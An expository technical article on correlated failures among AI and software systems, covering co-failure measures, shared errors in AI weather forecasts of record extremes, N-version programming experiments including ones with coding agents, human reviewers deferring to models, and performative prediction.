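Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong leaves out how often both are wrong. A pair that fails together once in 10,000 cases, always with the same answer, gets the maximum score of 1. A pair that fails together in one case in ten gets 0 if the wrong answers always differ, though it may be far more dangerous. If one detector mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and another mistakes her for a plastic bag, the car may still hit her. The measure is useless on yes-or-no tasks, because two wrong answers are always the same.

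For the résumés, Kim and colleagues instead measured the correlation between two models' residuals. A residual is the difference between a model's score and a human's score for the same case. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. But an unusual human score affects both models' residuals, so it can make unrelated models appear correlated.

Chance-adjusted agreement starts from the accuracy of each model. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of cases:

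p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually agree in this way on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and full agreement, their score is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed version that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

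A score like this is easy to misread without the models' accuracies. At a score of 0.5, two models that are 90% accurate both fail on 5.5% of cases, while two that are 99% accurate both fail on only about 0.5%. More accurate models can therefore err more alike and still fail together less often. The finding of greater similarity is a reason not to multiply their small error rates to estimate how often they fail together, but it doesn't show that joint failures are becoming more common.

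### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

These measures all depend on a baseline, the agreement expected from unrelated models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual baselines are too simple because some questions are hard for every model. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

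Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with an error probability of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error probability of 50%. Two models that err independently on each question will each be wrong on 6.8% of questions overall. A baseline that uses only these averages predicts that both models will be wrong on 0.46% of questions (6.8% × 6.8%). The actual rate is 2.5%, so the models look closely related even though they share only the questions. The corrupt input has the same effect, with corruption in place of difficulty.

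To separate difficulty from other causes, Jo and colleagues turned to item response theory, a method for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

P(model j gets item i right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is model j's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ sets how much ability matters on item i. Φ converts the sum to a probability. The residual is the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus this probability. The researchers calculated how strongly the residuals of different models correlate.

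They applied the method to answers from 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. When they treated all questions as equally hard, most models appeared strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

However, the method has to estimate difficulty from the same answers, which can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, even though these models probably share much of their design and training. Without other companies' models for comparison, the method attributed the shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added those models. They got the same result with models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Forty models of one type looked unrelated until the researchers added models of other types.

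Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of errors. In the extreme case, the baseline could list the models that will fail on each question, and no correlation would remain. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as normal.

When the analysis allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the Hugging Face models split into two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families more closely than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share errors beyond what question difficulty explains. They could not tell whether the same is true of the HELM models, because those models may be too similar for the analysis to detect what they have in common.

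The choice of baseline does not change the harm from a joint failure. In the example with easy and hard questions, the two models are both wrong on 2.5% of questions under any baseline. If two detectors miss a man in dark clothes at night, he is in the same danger whether the scene was hard for every model or both developers used the same training images.

The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. Suppose two vendors' camera models both miss a pedestrian at night. If the image contains too little information, another vendor's camera model will probably miss him too, and the car needs a different kind of sensor. If both training sets had too few night scenes, better data could help. Difficulty and gaps in the training data are not always separate causes, because a case may be hard for every current model because all the developers left it out of their data. Adjusting a measure of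 similarity for difficulty would then remove the shared weakness that a safety engineer is looking for.

### People whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looks for people whom every available system gets wrong. It arranges the results in a failure matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each system. It then counts the rows in which all the systems are right and the rows in which all are wrong, and compares these counts with what independent errors would produce. If three systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong for 0.1% of people and right for 72.9%.

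Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) covers nine commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, three each for images, speech and text. The data came from 11 datasets with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting studied, the systems all failed together and all succeeded together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

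Amazon's sentiment-analysis system became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, but mainly on texts that competing systems already classified correctly. The improvement therefore helped the worst-served people less than the accuracy figures suggested. Average accuracy can rise in this way while the co-failure rate stays almost unchanged.

The study also included diagnosis from images, which is safety-critical, unlike judging sentiment. It compared three dermatology models and two board-certified dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The models were all correct or all wrong more often than independence predicts on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones.

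The baseline ignores how hard each picture is, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies to the excess agreement overall, but it explains the difference between skin tones less well. If the pictures of darker skin had included more very hard and very easy cases, the dermatologists should have shown the same pattern. The cause is more likely something in how developers trained the models, such as using too few pictures of darker skin. But the study included so few pictures, models and doctors that this remains a guess.

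If the pattern holds more widely, a patient with dark skin whose app misses a melanoma may get the same wrong answer from a second app. A second doctor is not fully independent either. Across all the pictures, the doctors' results were more alike than the models'.

The researchers did not know how the companies had trained the nine commercial systems, so they could not determine what caused those shared failures. Kim and colleagues later studied part of that question in language models and found that models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes.

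### AI weather models on record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasts can be too high or too low, so we can use them to test directly whether learned models err in the same direction. Physics-based models calculate future weather from equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. They are much faster than physics-based models and often more accurate on average, and some weather services already use them.

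*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. It takes the highest and lowest values for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and counts any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate weather events was much smaller.

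Over all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). All three AI models erred in the same direction, forecasting temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

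Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to forecast records in the same places at the same times. They take this as a sign that the models err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. This is weaker evidence of shared error than the common direction of the models' errors, since models also agree when they are all correct.

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events in a model's training data, because similar weather may have occurred elsewhere. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that case in detail.

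The training method may also explain the cap. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 42°C in a place where the record is 40°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37.2°C. A model trained on squared error would therefore not forecast a record here, even if it had learned the probabilities perfectly. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may include a record.

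The way researchers choose cases can also favour HRES. If they score forecasts only on days when a record occurred, a forecaster who predicts records every day does well, because nobody counts the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and ran other tests, including one that selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still did better.

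*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared several scoring methods on the same forecasts for 2022, replacing Fuxi with Aurora, another AI model. The table gives the share of records each model missed and the ratio of records it forecast to records that occurred.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: forecast/actual | Cold: missed | Cold: forecast/actual | Wind: missed | Wind: forecast/actual |
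|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 1.52 | 49% | 0.95 | 62% | 0.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 0.37 | 94% | 0.10 | 96% | 0.18 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.48 | 91% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 0.38 | 65% | 0.45 | 90% | 0.15 |

The figures combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead. All three AI models predicted too few records of every kind, while HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records but about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. HRES missed the fewest records, but 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms, compared with 29% for Aurora.

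The ranking depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. HRES was generally best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. When the score also included false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which makes little sense for a warning service that considers a missed heatwave worse than an unnecessary alert.

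The paper does not report how often the AI models failed together, but the table also implies a lower limit. For heat records, the three models' miss rates add up to about 225%. If each record had been caught by at least one model, the total could not exceed 200%, so all three must have missed at least 25% of the heat records. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed 42%. For wind records, the same calculation gives at least 77%. Even with HRES as a fourth model, all four missed at least 39% of the wind records.

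Much of this shared error may be correctable. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. They differed mainly in calibration, meaning how well the forecast values match what happens on average. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper by Biegert and other colleagues, adjusted the forecasts for such biases and found that GraphCast and Fuxi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. A forecaster who knows that a model's values are too mild can issue a warning even when the forecast is below the record.

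Changing the training method can remove the bias at its source. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The AI systems produce a range of possible outcomes instead of one average. Of the heat records in 2022, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on lead time. The figures were 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext2.

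This time, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based system predicted, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 times for the AI systems. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. For heat, at least, the results suggest that the training objective is a larger problem than the shared historical data. A standard statistical correction also reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, but its forecasts of extremes still scored worse overall than those of the AI systems.

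The study covers only heat records from one year, so results for cold and wind records may differ. It also doesn't report how many records both AI systems missed, which a weather service would need to know before using one system to check the other.

All the systems in the 2022 comparisons started from ECMWF's analysis, its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the researchers scored the forecasts mainly against ECMWF analyses as well. Wessel and colleagues also checked their forecasts against weather stations, which confirmed the results. But if a satellite fault distorted the analysis, AI and physics-based forecasts could go wrong together. Some newer AI models avoid the shared analysis by forecasting directly from observations, though they may still depend on the same satellites.

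## Why a second model adds less protection than multiplication suggests

A channel is any part of a system that can do a safety job alone, such as a sensor, a program, a model or a person. If one channel fails once in 1,000 cases, an engineer can add another with the same failure rate and hope that both fail together only once in a million cases. Multiplying the rates this way is correct if the failures are independent, as they often roughly are for relays that wear out. In the first large-scale test, programs written by separate teams did not fail independently, and experiments with learned models have given similar results.

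In software, the idea became N-version programming. Several teams separately write programs from the same specification, the programs run on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned signals red if its two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that developers could test each version less, because voting would catch the remaining faults.

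### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two US universities write programs from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program reads radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

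Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

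Most of the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on about 126 of the same inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson could have rejected independence at a confidence level far above the 99% they reported.

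Having programmers work at different universities gave little protection against shared failures. One Irvine version failed on 97 inputs, and one of the Virginia versions also failed on 94 of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.2.

Some joint failures came from the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. But a shared mistake did not always cause joint failures. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but more than one failed on the same input only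 eight times. Counting shared mistakes is therefore a poor way to estimate how often programs fail together.

### What the critics disputed

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 tests were too few and that the task was too small. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own later experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

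Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the programmers had done their own testing. The later UCLA experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 new programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

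The reply is convincing on whether independence holds, but less convincing on how large the correlation usually is. All these programs were small, and students wrote them. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) also gives a reason to think the launch task exaggerates the correlation. Much of the task's output depends on conditions joined by "or", so an error in one condition doesn't change the output if another is already true.

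Suppose each of two programs independently gets a condition wrong with probability e. Let P₀ be the share of inputs on which no other condition hides the error. Each program then visibly fails with probability P₀e, and both do so with probability P₀e². Multiplying the two visible failure rates would give only P₀²e². Joint failures are therefore 1/P₀ times as common as multiplication predicts, or ten times as common if 10% of inputs expose the error. Bishop reports that such masking could multiply joint failures in the launch task by ten or a hundred. Masking also occurs in cars, where a failure to detect a pedestrian goes unnoticed if the car has already stopped at a red light.

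Majority voting among three versions still cut the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.07% of inputs for a single version to 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the voting groups' rate would have been about 0.0001%, so the actual rate was nearly 40 times as high. Estimates of the reduction from voting in other experiments vary widely. Bishop reports about a 4-fold reduction for the NASA programs and a 13-fold reduction in a later flight-control experiment, whereas the average rates that Knight and Leveson quote for the NASA programs imply a 30-fold reduction.

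### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published an explanation in 1985 that assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let the difficulty function t(x) be the probability that a program drawn from a given development process gets x wrong. If 10% of the programs the process might produce would fail on x, then t(x) = 0.1.

Now draw two programs independently from this process. On a given input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability t(x)². The joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of t², which the definition of variance splits into two parts:

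E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Multiplication gives (E[t])². Var(t) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two versions from the same process therefore fail together more often, on average, than multiplication predicts, even if the teams never communicate. Stricter isolation can't remove the extra failures, because the model already assumes perfect isolation.

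Suppose that two versions each have a 10% chance of failing on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and never fail on the rest. Each version fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, or one in 1,000. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails if at least two versions fail. On an input of difficulty t, this happens with probability 3t²(1−t) + t³ = 3t² − 2t³. The table applies the formulas to the example.

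| System | Fails when | If independent | With hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | It fails | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two versions | Both fail | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Three versions, majority vote | At least two fail | 0.000003 | 0.00028 |

Voting makes this system less than four times as reliable as a single version, whereas multiplication gives a factor of more than 300. On harder inputs, voting can increase the error rate. If the probability t that a version gets an input wrong is 0.5, a majority of three is wrong exactly as often as a single version. If t = 0.6, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises that towards 100%, because most of them make the mistake.

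Where stopping is safe, two versions can protect better than three. A system that stops whenever its two versions disagree is in danger only if both fail. In the example, this happens with probability 0.0001, about a third of the figure for majority voting among three. But the system also stops on the 0.18% of inputs where just one version fails. The extra stops are usually acceptable for a train but may not be for a robotaxi fleet, since San Francisco's blackout showed how disruptive it is when hundreds of cars stop at once.

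### Channels that differ on purpose

Two versions from the same process have the same difficulty function, but channels built by different methods may not. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in 1989. If one process has difficulty function t₁ and the other t₂, the joint failure rate is:

E[t₁t₂] = E[t₁]E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two channels that use different methods can fail together less often than independent channels would. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

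If 1% of inputs are hard for each method and t = 0.1, the rate of joint failure depends on how many of those inputs are hard for both. If the hard inputs are all the same, the channels fail together once in 10,000 cases, as before. If a tenth of them are the same, the channels fail together once in 100,000 cases. If none are the same, they never fail together. The channels' individual failure rates don't measure this overlap.

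Bishop describes a case of negative correlation in an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one erred only by giving a 1 where the answer was 0, and the other only by giving a 0 where the answer was 1, so they could never be wrong on the same input. Other pairs of faults in the experiment were strongly positively correlated, mostly because of problems in the requirements specification.

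Sensors that use different technology can still fail in the same situations. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart with cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The LiDAR was part of a safety monitor meant to detect obstacles in the cameras' blind spot. In a laboratory, it sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, so the backup was unreliable where the cameras could not see. Earlier tests in a fully virtual environment had not revealed the problem. The laboratory test took place in a cramped space early in the cart's development, and it shows how such an overlap can arise but not how common it is.

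Reliability engineers often summarise the overlap in a single number. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also take out its backup. If each of two similar channels fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1−β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, the term for shared failures, βp, contributes 0.0001, and the squared term, for coincidental failures, contributes less than 0.000001. Reducing p tenfold therefore reduces joint failures only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected from multiplication. The example with hard inputs also has a beta factor of 10%, because a version that has failed must have received a hard input, on which the other version fails 10% of the time.

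The beta factor suits identical pumps better than models from different developers. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the Virginia version failed in 97% of the cases where the Irvine version failed, but the Irvine version failed in only 4% of the cases where the Virginia version did, so no single β describes the pair. β can also rise as models improve. If developers fix the easy cases first, the remaining failures are mostly on inputs that are hard for every model. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes.

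### AI coding agents as the independent programmers

N-version programming remained rare partly because it requires paying several teams. Coding agents, in which a language model writes and tests code by itself, remove most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 "programmers". Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

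Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle also contains them, so these programs wrongly rejected points that fit. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Using a different programming language did not prevent the mistake, because it was in the method, not the code.

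Ron and colleagues present their results as strong evidence for N-version programming, because majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of that 387. Without it, the published counts imply a reduction from about 173 to about 123, so most of the improvement came from outvoting one unusually bad program. Voting did little to remove the mistake that many programs had in common. On the 419 shared inputs, 18 of the 48 programs failed (t = 0.375), and the voting formula lowers that failure rate only to about 0.32.

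None of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing the best agent would have helped more than voting across agents. That may not hold for other tasks, because this specification has been public since the 1980s and some models may have seen solutions to it in training.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved about a quarter. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

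Failures overlapped more on edge cases (such as inputs of the maximum permitted size), where a backup matters most. However, the baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies to the measured correlation.

### The ceiling set by the co-failure rate

A developer with many models can take a vote or build a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Both methods can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so the system is wrong whenever every model is wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate, the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong.

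In a single-author preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%, so the ceiling for any vote or router choosing among their answers was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so combining the models this way could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

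Chen also tried to predict the co-failure rate from correlations between pairs of models, the measure researchers usually report. The prediction was 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using each pair's own correlation, but the true rate was more than twice as high. Both calculations assume that a model fails when its hidden score falls below some threshold, and that these scores follow a joint normal distribution across models.

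Other assumptions would give other predictions. The bad-day and lockstep patterns described earlier had the same pairwise correlation but very different chances of total failure, and this can happen even when every pairwise correlation is zero. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong half the time. In the first case, four outcomes are equally likely: all three are wrong, only A is wrong, only B is wrong, or only C is wrong. In the second, the four equally likely outcomes are that none is wrong, only A and B are wrong, only A and C are wrong, or only B and C are wrong. In both cases, any two models are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and never in the second.

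The gap between the predicted and true co-failure rates grew with the number of models. The prediction from the average correlation matched the true rate for two models, but for all 67 the true rate was about 2.5 times the prediction. This would happen if there are some questions that every current model gets wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, those questions have t = 1, and adding more models of the same kind can't bring the co-failure rate below the share of such questions.

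The co-failure rate is based on only 17 events, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The predictions fall outside this interval, but it covers only sampling error. If the answer key were wrong for five of the 17 problems, the rate would drop to 3.6%. The analysis is also easy to get wrong. Chen reports that an earlier version used an unsuitable measure of correlation and overstated the gap as 32-fold. Two smaller tests support the same conclusion, with all models failing on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems and on 5 of 63 programming problems.

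A high ceiling is not always useful. For every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, so the ceiling, the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, was 100%. But if 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, and nobody would know which. When Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Routers, which choose a model for each question, also captured little of the available gain. In a test with 15 models on easier questions, the best router captured 9% of it, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

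Shared errors also limit the protection gained by combining detectors that find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured this limit in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. A single detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects. Five detectors of different designs were all wrong on 4.4%, while one detector given five camera views was wrong in all five on 9.7%. Some of the difference between 4.4% and 9.7% arises because the side cameras had a poorer view of the objects that counted in the test.

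In some pairs, design affected how often both detectors were wrong more than accuracy did. Two detectors from the YOLO family, a popular series of fast detectors, had error rates that added up to about 38%, and both were wrong on 14.5% of objects. FCOS and SSD, which have unrelated designs, had error rates that added up to 39%, but both were wrong on only 7.1%. If the errors had been independent, both detectors in either pair would have been wrong on at most about 4% of objects.

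Voting did not reliably get close to the ceiling. On a standard detection score that runs from 0 to 1, majority voting among the five detectors scored 0.559, while the best detector alone scored 0.588. Voting among four detectors scored 0.609, so adding the fifth and weakest made the result worse. All the images came from one simulated town, so the percentages may be quite different on real roads.

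### A person as the other channel

Hospitals and robotaxi companies often rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. A person seems very different from a learned model, and by Littlewood and Miller's argument that difference should help. But the two can still fail together, because the same cases are hard for both or because the person defers to the model.

Suppose a model misses 10% of tumours, and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. Multiplication suggests that both miss 2%. But the tumours the model misses may be unusually faint, so say the radiologist, working alone, would miss 40% of those. The joint figure rises to 4%. Now suppose she also accepts the model's all-clear without a proper look in half of the cases where it is wrong. Of the tumours the model misses, she then misses the 50% she never properly looked for and 40% of the rest, which makes 70%. Together they miss 7%.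 In general:

P(both miss) = p[d + (1−d)q]

Here p is the model's miss rate, d is the probability that the person defers when the model misses something, and q is the person's own miss rate on such cases.

In this example, the hospital is still right to use the model. If the radiologist accepts all its correct findings, the pair detects 93% of tumours, compared with 80% for her alone. But she now catches only 30% of the tumours the model misses, when she could have caught 60%. A clinical study that reports only the combined accuracy would show the improvement but not this loss. To measure deference, researchers have to show the same scans to comparable doctors with and without the model's output, and separately report the results for scans the model gets wrong.

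The way an organisation arranges the work can make a human reviewer's errors overlap completely with the model's. If a radiologist sees only the scans that the model has flagged, she can correct false alarms but can't catch tumours the model missed. If a remote operator sees the road only through a robotaxi's cameras, a dirty lens can mislead both the operator and the driving software.

There is some evidence on whether people absorb language models' errors, but it comes from forecasting, not medicine. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

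This correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. If two forecasters both correctly give a 50% chance of heads on each of many coin tosses, their errors on each toss are both +0.5 or both −0.5, so the correlation is 1 even though neither made a mistake. But all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which unpredictable outcomes are unlikely to explain.

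Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If forecasters had started to defer to language models, their predictions should have moved towards the models' predictions by more than the true outcomes would explain. The estimated effect was small and not statistically significant. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out some influence. It also didn't record which forecasters had used a language model, and it compared their predictions with those of newer models than the ones they could have consulted.

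Another comparison suggests that people and models may share errors even when people don't defer to the models. Before ChatGPT's release, the forecasters' average errors across five subject areas already resembled those of the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro attributes this to the models learning human biases from their training data. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what deference would produce. With only five subject areas, either figure could easily be due to chance.

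Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to the models. They were much more accurate than the models, and they could take weeks to revise a prediction. A radiologist who has a few minutes for each scan and sees the model's marks from the start has much less chance to form her own view.

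## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

The comparisons so far mostly scored models against outcomes the models couldn't affect, such as an exam's answer key or the temperature on a given day. But doctors act on the predictions of a hospital's model, so those predictions affect the records later used to score the model.

Prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return.

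On a road, acting on a prediction can change the outcome within seconds. Suppose a robotaxi's model predicts that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait, so the car doesn't slow down. She waits because she sees that it isn't slowing. The log records a correct prediction, though she might have crossed if the car had braked.

Weather forecasting mostly avoids this problem, because a forecast of wind speed has no effect on the wind. But a forecast of how many people a storm will injure can change that number, because a warning may persuade people to leave.

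### Stable and optimal models

Developers normally assume that their data come from one fixed distribution, whatever model they deploy. The theory of performative prediction replaces this with a distribution D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model. D(θ) describes the cases and outcomes that arise while that model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, define a model's performative risk as its expected loss on the data it induces:

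PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss function. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to score them.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that its deployment induces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment induces.

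Stability is fairly easy to check. The developers collect data while the model is in use, train a new model on them and see whether it does better on those data. If it doesn't, the deployed model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model, even if another model would have had a lower loss after deployment. Optimality is much harder to certify, because it requires knowing how every alternative model would have performed on the data that its own deployment would have produced, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

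### When repeated retraining settles

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit a new model to them and repeat. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a theorem, first proved by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, that gives a condition for this process to settle on a single stable model:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that ratio.

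The simplest case is a model that outputs a single number θ, where the outcome y depends on that number:

y = m + aθ + noise

With squared error as the loss and noise that averages zero, the best prediction is the average outcome. Each round of retraining therefore replaces θ with m + aθ. The only value this leaves unchanged is θ* = m/(1−a). Subtracting θ* from both sides shows what happens to the gap:

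new θ − θ* = a(old θ − θ*)

If |a| is below 1, the gap shrinks with each retraining and the model converges to m/(1−a). If |a| is above 1, the gap grows and retraining diverges, unless the model started exactly at θ*. The theorem gives the same boundary, because for squared error γ and β are equal and ε is |a|.

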